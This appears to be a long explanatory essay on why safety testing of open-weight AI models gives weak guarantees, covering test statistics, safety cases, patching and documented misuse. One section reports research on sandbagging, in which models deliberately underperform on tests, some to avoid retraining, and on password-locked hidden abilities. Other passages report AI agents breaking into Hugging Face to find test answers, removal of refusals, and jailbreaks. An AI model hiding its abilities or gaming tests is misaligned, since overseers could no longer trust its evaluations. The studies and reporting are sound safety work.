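A model's test score is a lower bound on what it could achieve on that test, but may overstate the harm it could do in practice. This is especially likely in biology, where explaining on paper why an experiment failed is easier than growing a pathogen, which takes physical skill, equipment and material. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss would also be less useful for laboratory work that depends on seeing what has happened, because it reads only text.

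OpenAI tried to make its questions more realistic. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, then described what would happen if someone did a step wrong. The model had to explain how to fix the problem. This tests practical knowledge better than multiple choice, but the model still never has to carry out the fix.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate even a model's theoretical knowledge. The smallest Llama model in the safety-gap study scored 55% on WMDP's biology questions, but always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the same questions, so the model's score may reflect little real knowledge of biology.

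Automatic graders introduce errors in both directions. For the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a combination of AI models judged whether answers were harmful. It passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as hazardous. If the true share of hazardous answers is *h*, the grader will on average report:

0.836*h* + 0.379(1 − *h*)

At these error rates, a model that gave hazardous answers 10% of the time would appear to give them about 42% of the time, and one that gave them 90% of the time would appear to give them 79%. The benchmark's makers advise against treating the rates as precise and use them mainly to compare models with a fixed reference. The grader's error rates are for identifying harmful answers, so they don't measure how often tests miss dangerous capabilities.

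### Can testers catch a model that hides its ability?

All the errors so far could occur even when a model performs as well as it can. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A malicious developer could train it to do this, much as Volkswagen designed cars to hide their emissions from inspectors. A model might also learn to sandbag for its own ends, such as avoiding retraining.

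*Propensities Please* (2026) describes one way to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The researchers train a model on invented documents stating that models that score too high on a certain test will lose some of their abilities. They then give it data-analysis questions, sometimes labelled as a dangerous-capability evaluation. They count an answer as sandbagging only if it is wrong and another AI model judges from the written reasoning that the error was deliberate. This separates deliberate failure from ordinary mistakes, but it could miss sandbagging that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. The design also can't show how often leading open-weight models recognise real tests, because the researchers label the test and teach the model why it matters.

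The best evidence on detection comes from experiments in which researchers hide an ability in a model and challenge others to find it. They often hide the ability by "password-locking" the model, training it to perform well only when the prompt contains a secret password. The password also lets them prove that the ability is there.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover password-locked abilities without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on poor examples recovered less, no matter how many the team used. The need for good examples could be a serious limitation if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human expert, because nobody could write one.

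*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a harder contest. One team prepared five models. Two hid abilities, and the other three were harmless decoys, some with odd habits such as using double negatives. A second team had to identify the two that were underperforming.

The testers first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labelling all three decoys as sandbagging. They then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This exposed the model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

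Training on one correct answer from the test fully restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. A tester assessing danger can still use the higher score, whatever caused the increase, because they mainly need to know how capable the model can become.

The two studies differ on whether training a model on some tasks restores its ability on others. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one kind of task could unlock other kinds, even those locked behind different passwords. Taylor and colleagues found that training on tasks where a model was not underperforming did not restore its ability on tasks where it was. In that case, a skill could stay hidden if testers never thought to examine it.

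Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate a detection rate because they had only one team of testers and ten models, five of them from a practice round. A simple calculation supports them. If testers find one of two planted abilities, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 1% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was at least 90%, they would have to find 29 planted abilities out of 29, since testers with a 90% rate would do that just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹).

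Even then, the rate would apply only to abilities like the planted ones. Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to, but a model that writes out its plan might be easier to catch. More recent work uses harder cases. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a model whose internal activity, as well as its answers, changes when the password is missing.

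### What testers gain from having the weights

In Taylor and colleagues' contest, the most effective method required training the models. Anyone with suitable hardware can train an open-weight model. Outside testers of closed models usually have only black-box access, so they can't inspect or retrain the model. Casper and others criticised such limited access in a 2024 paper on AI audits, which Greenblatt and colleagues cite as arguing that fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses.

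Developers of closed models can run the same tests on them, and OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals in its study. Outside testers can get that kind of access only from the developer, and SaferAI did not have it when it tested Claude Opus 4.7.

Testers of open-weight models can alter the weights but often don't. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without removing its refusals, and Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro only from the outside. The computation required is not always the obstacle, at least for small models, since Che and colleagues found that altering a model took less computation than the strongest prompt attacks.

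For the largest models, hardware is a more serious problem. With eight powerful data-centre chips, Dombrowski and colleagues could use only one of their two methods for removing safeguards on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Kimi K3 is about seven times as large. A university group can download it but may be unable to retrain it, which leaves the most thorough tests of the strongest open-weight models to governments, large companies and well-funded attackers.

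## Why can testing not give a strong guarantee?

Even a tester with enough hardware to retrain the largest open-weight models could not prove one of them safe, because no finite set of tests can cover every prompt, tool and course of training that might bring out a dangerous capability. Tests can still show that a capability is rare or unlikely, and under certain assumptions testers can estimate statistically how unlikely it is, but most of those assumptions are in doubt when a model's weights are open.

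### One model, many later versions

The developer of a closed model only needs to show that customers can't get dangerous help from one model, through one service, with its current filters. If that claim is wrong, the developer can change the service. The publisher of an open-weight model needs a claim that covers every version anyone will ever make. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what other people can do with a model without the developer's knowledge, including combining it with other models and building it into an agent that uses tools. Nobody can test those versions before release because they don't exist yet.

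Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI safety, but their main example is hard to dismiss. In an early test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. A later project gave the model better supporting software without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

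Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing for misuse could work in principle, if testers were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. The developer of a closed model can give its testers that advantage by letting them fine-tune the model, or use a version without safety training, while keeping the weights secure. Once the weights are public, attackers are on "essentially the same footing" as testers. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably still outperform amateurs, though perhaps not governments. But an amateur can download a version that an expert has modified.

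A model might also behave dangerously only when it meets a rare trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that outside testing cannot reliably separate safe models from unsafe ones if the tests are likely to hit the trigger at most about once. If someone has hidden the trigger with cryptography, testers with realistic computing power cannot find it from outside. Examining the model's internal activity, which open weights allow, can overcome these limits, but an examination before release covers only the model as it was then.

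### How much does a clean result rule out?

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of succeeding at every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a result is surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest success rate that would not make *n* straight failures surprising is therefore the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05:

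*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it never managed to run code of its choice. The 95% upper bound on its true success rate is still about 7%, so the test does not rule out that the model would succeed once in every 14 or 15 attempts.

Suppose the true success rate is 1% per attempt. A tester who makes 41 attempts will see no successes about two-thirds of the time (0.99⁴¹ ≈ 0.66). An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The tester could therefore accurately report no successes even though the attacker would probably succeed.

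| Test result | True success rates it leaves open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 successes in 41 | Up to 7% |
| 0 in 299 | Up to 1% |
| 0 in 2,995 | Up to 0.1% |
| 0 in 29,956 | Up to 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared such sample sizes with eight widely used sets of safety questions. The largest set had 2,100 questions, which is more than enough to test for harms that occur once in 100 answers but too few for those that occur once in 1,000. Testing long attacks costs much more than asking questions. AISI estimates that one full attempt by GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network costs $46, so 2,995 attempts would cost about $138,000. A government could afford that, but ruling out a rate of 0.01% in the same way would cost about $1.4 million for a single model on a single network.

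A few successes in a small number of attempts also leave the true success rate uncertain. Kimi K3 completed its simulated network once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. On a later network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded three times in ten and Mythos 5 succeeded twice in ten. Those results are compatible with true rates of 7% to 65% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5, so, judging from that network alone, either model could be much better at attacking than the other.

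The calculations are too optimistic if the attempts are not independent. Test writers often produce several versions of the same question, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 questions are equivalent to only about 1,600 independent ones.

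Skilled testers can learn much more from each trial. A team might bring out a dangerous capability in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable models. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because that result is nine times as likely with an acceptable model (90%) as with a dangerous one (10%). Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence, if a dangerous model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000.

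This is a good reason to employ experts instead of writing ever longer lists of questions. But the team has to know its success rate, which means practising on models known to have the capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the model's last reply, has completed only one trial. Counting it as a hundred would make a failure to find the capability look like far stronger evidence of its absence than it is.

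### Attackers choose their own tasks

All these bounds apply to real attacks only if attackers' tasks resemble those in the test. Kaur shows that without some such link between the test and actual use, a clean test result places no limit on the rate of harm in actual use, since the harm could be concentrated in situations that the test rarely includes.

Attackers make this problem worse because they can look for whatever a model does best. Suppose there are 1,000 types of software that someone might want to attack, and a model can reliably break into just one of them, so its average success rate is 0.1%. A tester who picks 41 types at random has about a 4% chance of including the vulnerable one. The tester's low average would be correct but almost useless as a guide to the danger, because an attacker who discovers the vulnerable type, or reads about it on a forum, can target it and succeed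 every time.

Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots, to see how closely tests match real use. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This doesn't establish how well the tests represent attacks, because most of the messages were ordinary requests and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to use for comparison. Such a collection might improve safety testing more than another thousand invented prompts would.

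Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). If a car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, it probably fails less than once per million miles on similar roads. But human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the estimate would then no longer hold. People who want to misuse a model react to its weaknesses much more deliberately than drivers react to self-driving cars.

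### What if 20 developers each promise to be careful?

A perfect test of one model would say nothing about the next company's model. Attackers need only one dangerous open-weight model, so the safety of the whole arrangement depends on its least careful member. Suppose 20 developers accept a norm that they will test thoroughly and hold back dangerous weights, and each has a 95% chance of keeping to it for a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 comply is:

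0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each of the 20 has a 95% chance of keeping to the norm in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 do so is only 36%. Over three independent years, it falls to about 5%. For a 95% chance that all 20 comply in a single year, each would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

If 1,000 people could each publish a dangerous version of a model, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of choosing not to, there would be only about a 37% chance that all of them held back (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The number of people who modify models is much larger than 1,000.

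Independence is a strong assumption. Engineers once hoped to build extremely reliable systems by running several separately written programs together, expecting that they would rarely fail at the same time. Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that experiments cannot establish this at the reliability levels aircraft need. Developers influence one another even more directly than such programs do. If one company publishes a dangerous model, its rivals may decide that restraint is now pointless.

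If each developer is still 95% reliable, the chance that all 20 comply in a given year could in theory be anywhere from zero, if exactly one of them broke the norm each year, to 95%, if they always acted together. Imitation between rivals would probably push the chance above the 36% expected if they acted independently, but it would also mean that when one developer broke the norm, many others did too.

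The calculation also treats every breach as dangerous, but most developers could skip their tests without causing severe harm because their models are too weak. If only five of the 20 have models near a dangerous level, the chance that all five comply is about 77%. That is much better, but a 23% chance of a breach that nobody can reverse is still high.

### The weights stay the same, but their uses change

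A test measures how a model performs with the tools, prompts and computing power available at the time. Published weights never change, but people keep finding better ways to use them. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% came from supporting software that nobody had written when the model was first tested. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning significantly improved on models' advertised performance. They call this unused potential a "capability overhang" and say that researchers do not understand it well for open-weight models.

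Cheaper computing raises the risk even if no one invents anything. If a model succeeds at an attack once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who can afford 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of success. If the price of an attempt halves every year, the same budget buys 800 attempts three years later, and the chance rises to about 55%.

Combining models can make up for what each one lacks. An open-weight model might write good attack code but lose track of a long plan, while another model plans well but refuses to write the code. Someone could use the second model to plan the attack and the first to write the code. Testers who examined each model separately might find that neither could complete an attack.

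A model can also become less dangerous with time. Software makers fix flaws, so a hacking model from 2026 may be of little use against well-maintained systems in 2029. However, many organisations are slow to install updates, and biological threats have no comparable quick fix. A clean test result therefore needs an expiry date, after which the developer can repeat the test. If the model then fails, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning.

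Testers may not be able to predict these changes in time. Several companies' safety policies rely on "precursor" capabilities, simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones and so give a warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two may appear together, or so close together that a developer has no time to respond. Better ways of using models could improve both at once.

### Could a mathematical proof do better?

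Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone will always be insufficient for the most dangerous AI systems. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, they note, and users got past its safeguards within a day. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which would come with a proof or a reliable upper limit on the chance of harm. It has three parts:

- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
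- **A safety specification:** an exact statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier:** a program that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For an AI system that controls an electricity grid, the world model might be a set of equations for how the grid responds to changes in supply. The specification might require the voltage to stay within certain limits, and the verifier would prove that no command from the controller could push the voltage outside those limits. The proof would cover every case the equations describe, including those a tester would never think to try.

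Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory. But bridge builders know what loads their bridges have to carry, whereas a specification for a general-purpose language model would have to define harm across almost everything people use text for.

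*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules that a proof could use, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that a proof about biological harm would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and notes that scientists still don't know what much of human RNA does. A proponent of formal verification who replied to the post accepted most of its specific points but thought that more powerful adversaries and more mathematically capable AI would change the outlook.

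Faster AI progress may well make proofs easier to find, but it does not fill the gaps in our knowledge of biology. The critics therefore have the better case on biological weapons, but the proponents have a good one on software, where the rules are complete because people wrote them.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a limit on filters, which are programs that check a model's output against a policy. If the model can produce any finite text, a filter can block everything forbidden and allow everything permitted only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text is permitted. A ban on a fixed list of words meets this condition. For policies that no algorithm can decide, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The paper recommends that policymakers distinguish proven guarantees from reliability that is only measured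 or expected, but it does not conclude that filters are useless.

A simpler difficulty with open-weight models is that a proof applies only to one exact system, which often includes a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's actions before they take effect. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the gatekeeper or fine-tune them into a different system, and the proof will no longer apply.

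Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved away from plans for this kind of gatekeeper. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led, had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind one. In November 2025 the programme abandoned a competition to fund a specialist AI team because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). By May 2026 its new director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for proving that software and infrastructure are secure. These proofs protect a system from whole classes of attack whichever model the attacker uses, so they are more relevant to open weights than the original plan was.

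### Do other industries manage without certainty?

No safety field offers certainty, so it would be unreasonable to demand it of AI developers alone. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing one copy of a flight-control system to show that it meets the usual standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, would take over a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years. People still fly, and in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) notes that the service records of recent airliners had supported their engineers' judgement.

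Littlewood also describes how engineers assessed the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts decided that the evidence supported only a weaker claim of one failure in 1,000. A new review of the rest of the plant, which had a much simpler hard-wired backup, showed that the weaker claim was enough.

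The Sizewell approach works well for accidents, such as a hospital's assistant giving a wrong dose. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because an attacker searches for the weakest point in a model's protections. Reactor operators can also shut a reactor down if they discover a fault, and they control the backup. The publisher of an open-weight model has to rely on other people's backups, such as well-maintained software or companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. The publisher can reasonably make a modest claim about its own model only if those protections are in place.

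The usual way to set out such reasoning is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on inability, which holds that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This kind of argument suits open-weight models better than one based on refusals or filters, which users can remove. But users might still invalidate it by adding a capability, and the paper doesn't claim that its sketch would be sufficient.

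Arguments that a model is safe can overlook ways it could cause harm. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because this would take the stealth of a highly skilled human. Six external reviewers spent about four months of combined working time on the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports their objection that ordinary mistakes can do severe harm without any stealth. In 2012, for example, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

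The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or the model with its tools, who would use it, or how long the argument would remain valid. DeepMind could have answered these questions because the case concerned use inside its own company. For an open-weight model, the case would have to cover use by anyone, with any tools, indefinitely.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that confidence in a safety case can fall towards zero when the case depends on many independent claims that must all be true. As with the 20 developers, 20 claims that are each 95% certain give only 36% confidence in the conclusion. A case with a few well-supported claims, or several separate arguments for the same conclusion, should justify more confidence.

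A safety margin can make up for some of the uncertainty. Suppose a company regards 50% on a hacking test as the danger level. Its model scores 10%, and the company's best fine-tuning raises that to 18%. The company might assume that attackers could achieve three times that 8-point gain, which gives 34%, and publish the model. This is sensible if later improvements are about as large as expected. But the new software for GPT-4 Turbo added 66 points, which would have taken this model far past the danger level. A company should therefore base its margin on the largest gains anyone has achieved with similar models, and sometimes no margin on the test will be wide enough.

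### Which models can testers clear with confidence?

Testing is much better at ruling out common successes than rare ones. The leading closed models gained full control in about 20 of the 41 V8 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A model that succeeded half the time would almost never fail 41 times in a row, so K3, as tested, was almost certainly weaker than the leaders. Even a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 41 tasks only about 1% of the time. Kaur makes the same point about harmful answers. If a harm would occur in one answer in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer would be.

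Testers can therefore clear a model with some confidence if it is far below a dangerous level. A small translation model that cannot write a working program, even after serious fine-tuning and with good tools, will not be able to hack into a bank. The wide margin matters because, as Barnett and Thiergart warn, a model that only just fails at each part of a dangerous task might learn the rest from examples in its prompt. Attackers also have little reason to spend time and money improving a weak model.

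A developer about to publish the strongest open-weight model has none of these advantages. Its model is likely to be near the danger level in at least one area, so the margin is small and the successes that matter may be rare. Attackers also have more reason to work on it than on any other model they can download.

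## What happens after a dangerous model has been released?

After a tester reports that a published model is dangerous, people can make the model harder to find, limit what hosting companies' customers do with it, or repair the things it might be used to attack. Only repairs offer much protection against someone who already has a copy, and they work far better against hacking than against biological weapons.

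A report that a model is dangerous may come late. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Italian site noze, and CAISI's assessment followed 23 days later.

### From removal to repair

Removing a model from platforms mainly affects people who haven't downloaded it yet. Ariel Blanco's article *GLM-5.3*, written for the web host Donweb, reports that developers published versions of the model without its refusals within days. Anthropic's researchers made their own version on their first attempt, with about $4,400 of computing. If platforms removed every such copy, someone who had only the original weights would need some skill and a few thousand dollars to make another, which would deter a casual user but not a ransomware gang.

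Hosting companies' filters can affect even some people who have a copy of the model, because they may lack the hardware to run it. Saxe writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the earlier GLM-5.2 could run privately on eight H200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Anyone without such a machine has to pay a company to run the model, and that company could refuse to help with an attack.

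*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how a team at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser without triggering a safeguard or refusal from any provider, including Z.ai. The team had described the work as a security exercise, but says its actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. A filter strict enough to stop the team would also have stopped defenders doing the same work, so hosts would need to know who their customers are to tell the two apart. Saxe expects criminals to set up their own paid services for people who want to avoid such scrutiny.

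Warning the people who maintain a piece of software about a flaw can protect it against every copy of the model, though each repair fixes only one flaw. The Epoch team told Mozilla about a previously unpublished flaw that the team's attacks had used, and Mozilla fixed it in the Firefox version of 27 October. Users who installed the update were then safe from attacks through that flaw, whichever model an attacker had.

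Warnings can also leak. In October 2026 researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, quotes the security engineer Dan Lorenc, whose team learned on a Friday that something serious was coming in PHP. That night the team found the flaw independently by telling a leading AI model little more than to look for bad vulnerabilities. An attacker with a good enough model could use the same hint to find the flaw.

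The maintainers had planned to publish the fix on 21 October, but news of the flaw leaked more than six hours early. Several sites went offline while they waited for the fix, and the forum 4chan stopped accepting posts. Amazon reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaw since 17 October, so keeping it secret for longer would not have protected everyone.

### How fast would patching have to be?

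Publishing a repair to an open-source program such as Firefox creates a danger, because attackers can study the repair and work out what was wrong before users receive the update. Security researchers call the time between publication and delivery the patch gap. It used to matter less because exploiting it took time and expertise.

Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work instead, using only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

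The team wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but it spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, so a beginner could not have bought the result for $1,000. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the team had spent about as much again. However, somebody only has to do the preparation once and can then share or sell it.

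Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. Suppose a repair appears in the public code at a random moment between two updates, *T* hours apart, and an attacker needs *a* hours to turn it into an attack. If *a* is less than *T*, the attacker can use the attack before the next update for an average of:

(*T* − *a*)² / (2*T*) hours

With weekly updates (*T* = 168), the exposure is about 43 hours for a two-day attack and about 72 hours for a 12-hour attack. Daily updates would cut it to zero for the two-day attack and 3 hours for the 12-hour attack. The real exposure is longer because some repairs wait in a test version first and users don't install updates immediately.

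Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, and moving them from test versions to users sooner. Both would help against people who already have GLM-5.3, without anyone needing to know who they are. But faster releases leave less time to check that a fix doesn't break something else, which matters much more to a hospital than to someone reading the news in a browser.

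Releasing a safer successor is the least effective response, because attackers have no reason to replace the old model with one that is less useful to them. The successor may also not be safer. Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training, but the model was still much better at hacking than Kimi K3. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because those models are closed, their developers can change them for every user, which developers of open-weight models cannot do.

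Some governments seem to have accepted that repair is the main option left. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action about AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the agencies to believe that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users.

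### What misuse have investigators documented?

Investigators can often show that an attack happened but not that the attacker used an open-weight model. Both must be shown before the attack counts as misuse of such a model. The cases below differ greatly in how strong the evidence is that the attacker used one.

| Case | What happened | Link to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Malware sent to Ukrainian officials, July 2025 | A real spying campaign | Firm: the malware's code named the model |
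| "PromptLock" ransomware, August 2025 | A university prototype, not an attack | Firm, but no misuse |
| Russian-language hacking forums, June 2026 | Users discussed getting GLM-5.2 to help them | Firm for interest; no attack attributed |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | A real intrusion by AI agents | None: the attacking models were OpenAI's |
| Attacks on PHP sites, October 2026 | Real exploitation, reported by Amazon | Unknown |

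Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported the first case. The malware used Hugging Face's programming interface to prompt Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for searching the victim's computer and copying documents. CERT-UA attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The attackers gained little from the model, since a competent programmer could have written those commands in advance.

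Alarming reports can easily mislead. The security company ESET announced PromptLock, built around OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but it later emerged that researchers at New York University had created it.

Attribution was also difficult at Hugging Face. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the intruders were OpenAI models looking for the answers to tests that OpenAI staff had set them. Without OpenAI's information, the case might still be in the "unknown" row.

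The forum discussions are good evidence that criminals wanted to use GLM-5.2. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that users were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak the model, and some shared ways to do it. But he said that many of the AI-generated attacks and malicious programs researchers had found in real use weren't very good, and that hackers were not yet skilled enough with AI to do what they wanted. He said this in June, two months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

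### Lambert's argument and the missing logs

People had warned that an open-weight model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cripple computer systems on an unprecedented scale. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the research institute Ai2, treated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the first such model. In "The cyber risk discourse is broken", published on 6 October 2026, six weeks after GLM-5.3's release, he called the warning a falsifiable prediction and argued that the harm had not appeared, citing little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April.

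According to Blanco's article, Lambert also writes in the post that public records tie most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models, and that the true answer will take years to emerge. Blanco replies that an attack can happen without anyone attributing it to a particular model.

Saxe had explained in June why that might happen often. An attacker using a hosted model leaves a record of targets and methods that the provider can search later, and Saxe thinks this risk had helped keep attackers away from the best models. Someone running GLM-5.2 on their own machines in a warehouse leaves no such record. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin also told Axios that a local user can operate "with zero visibility to any provider or defender".

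Public records could therefore greatly understate the share of attacks that use open-weight models. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open-weight ones. The closed models' providers find 30 attacks in their logs and report them, while investigators trace two of the open-weight attacks. Closed models would then account for 30 of the 32 publicly known attacks, or 94%, although their true share was half. Even in the best-supported case in the table, the attackers used an open-weight model through a hosting company's interface, not on a private machine.

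Without logs, nobody can tell which model was used in an attack, but people would still have noticed if hospitals or power grids had been shut down in the first six weeks after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert's evidence therefore counts fairly strongly against the prediction of immediate, widespread breakdown, but it is poor evidence that few criminals use the model. It is also more informative about ransomware than about spying, because a ransomware gang has to contact its victims to get paid, whereas a spy may go unnoticed in a network for years.

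The claim about April is weaker still, because defenders used the intervening months to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that selected security teams used Mythos Preview, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. These vulnerabilities were not necessarily repaired, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its limited release worked. Still, attackers with GLM-5.3 in September faced better-prepared targets than attackers with Mythos would have faced in April, so a quiet September is weak evidence of what an open-weight Mythos would have done then.

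In an earlier Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert called the delay before open models match closed ones "a total blessing" and put it at 6 to 18 months. AISI estimates the delay for hacking at 4 to 7 months, which suggests that defenders now have less time than Lambert assumed.

A run of serious flaws in widely used software followed, including the ones in PHP, and people in the industry called it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) partly reconsidered the original argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert still largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry maintains software.

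Lambert also revisited the other side's warnings from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had predicted "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe", and Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. Only Wiblin's prediction clearly describes something worse than what happened in October. The dispute is therefore partly about how bad things must get before the warnings count as correct, which nobody had agreed on beforehand.

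Black October does not settle the argument over GLM-5.3. Researchers used a closed model to find the PHP flaws, and Mowshowitz does not say which model, if any, the attackers used. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system was working, but it could equally mean that the system had little spare capacity.

### The case for openness

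The best-known defence of open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to American policymakers dated 24 July. The signatories admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against prohibiting open weights because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to pay for shared datasets and tests.

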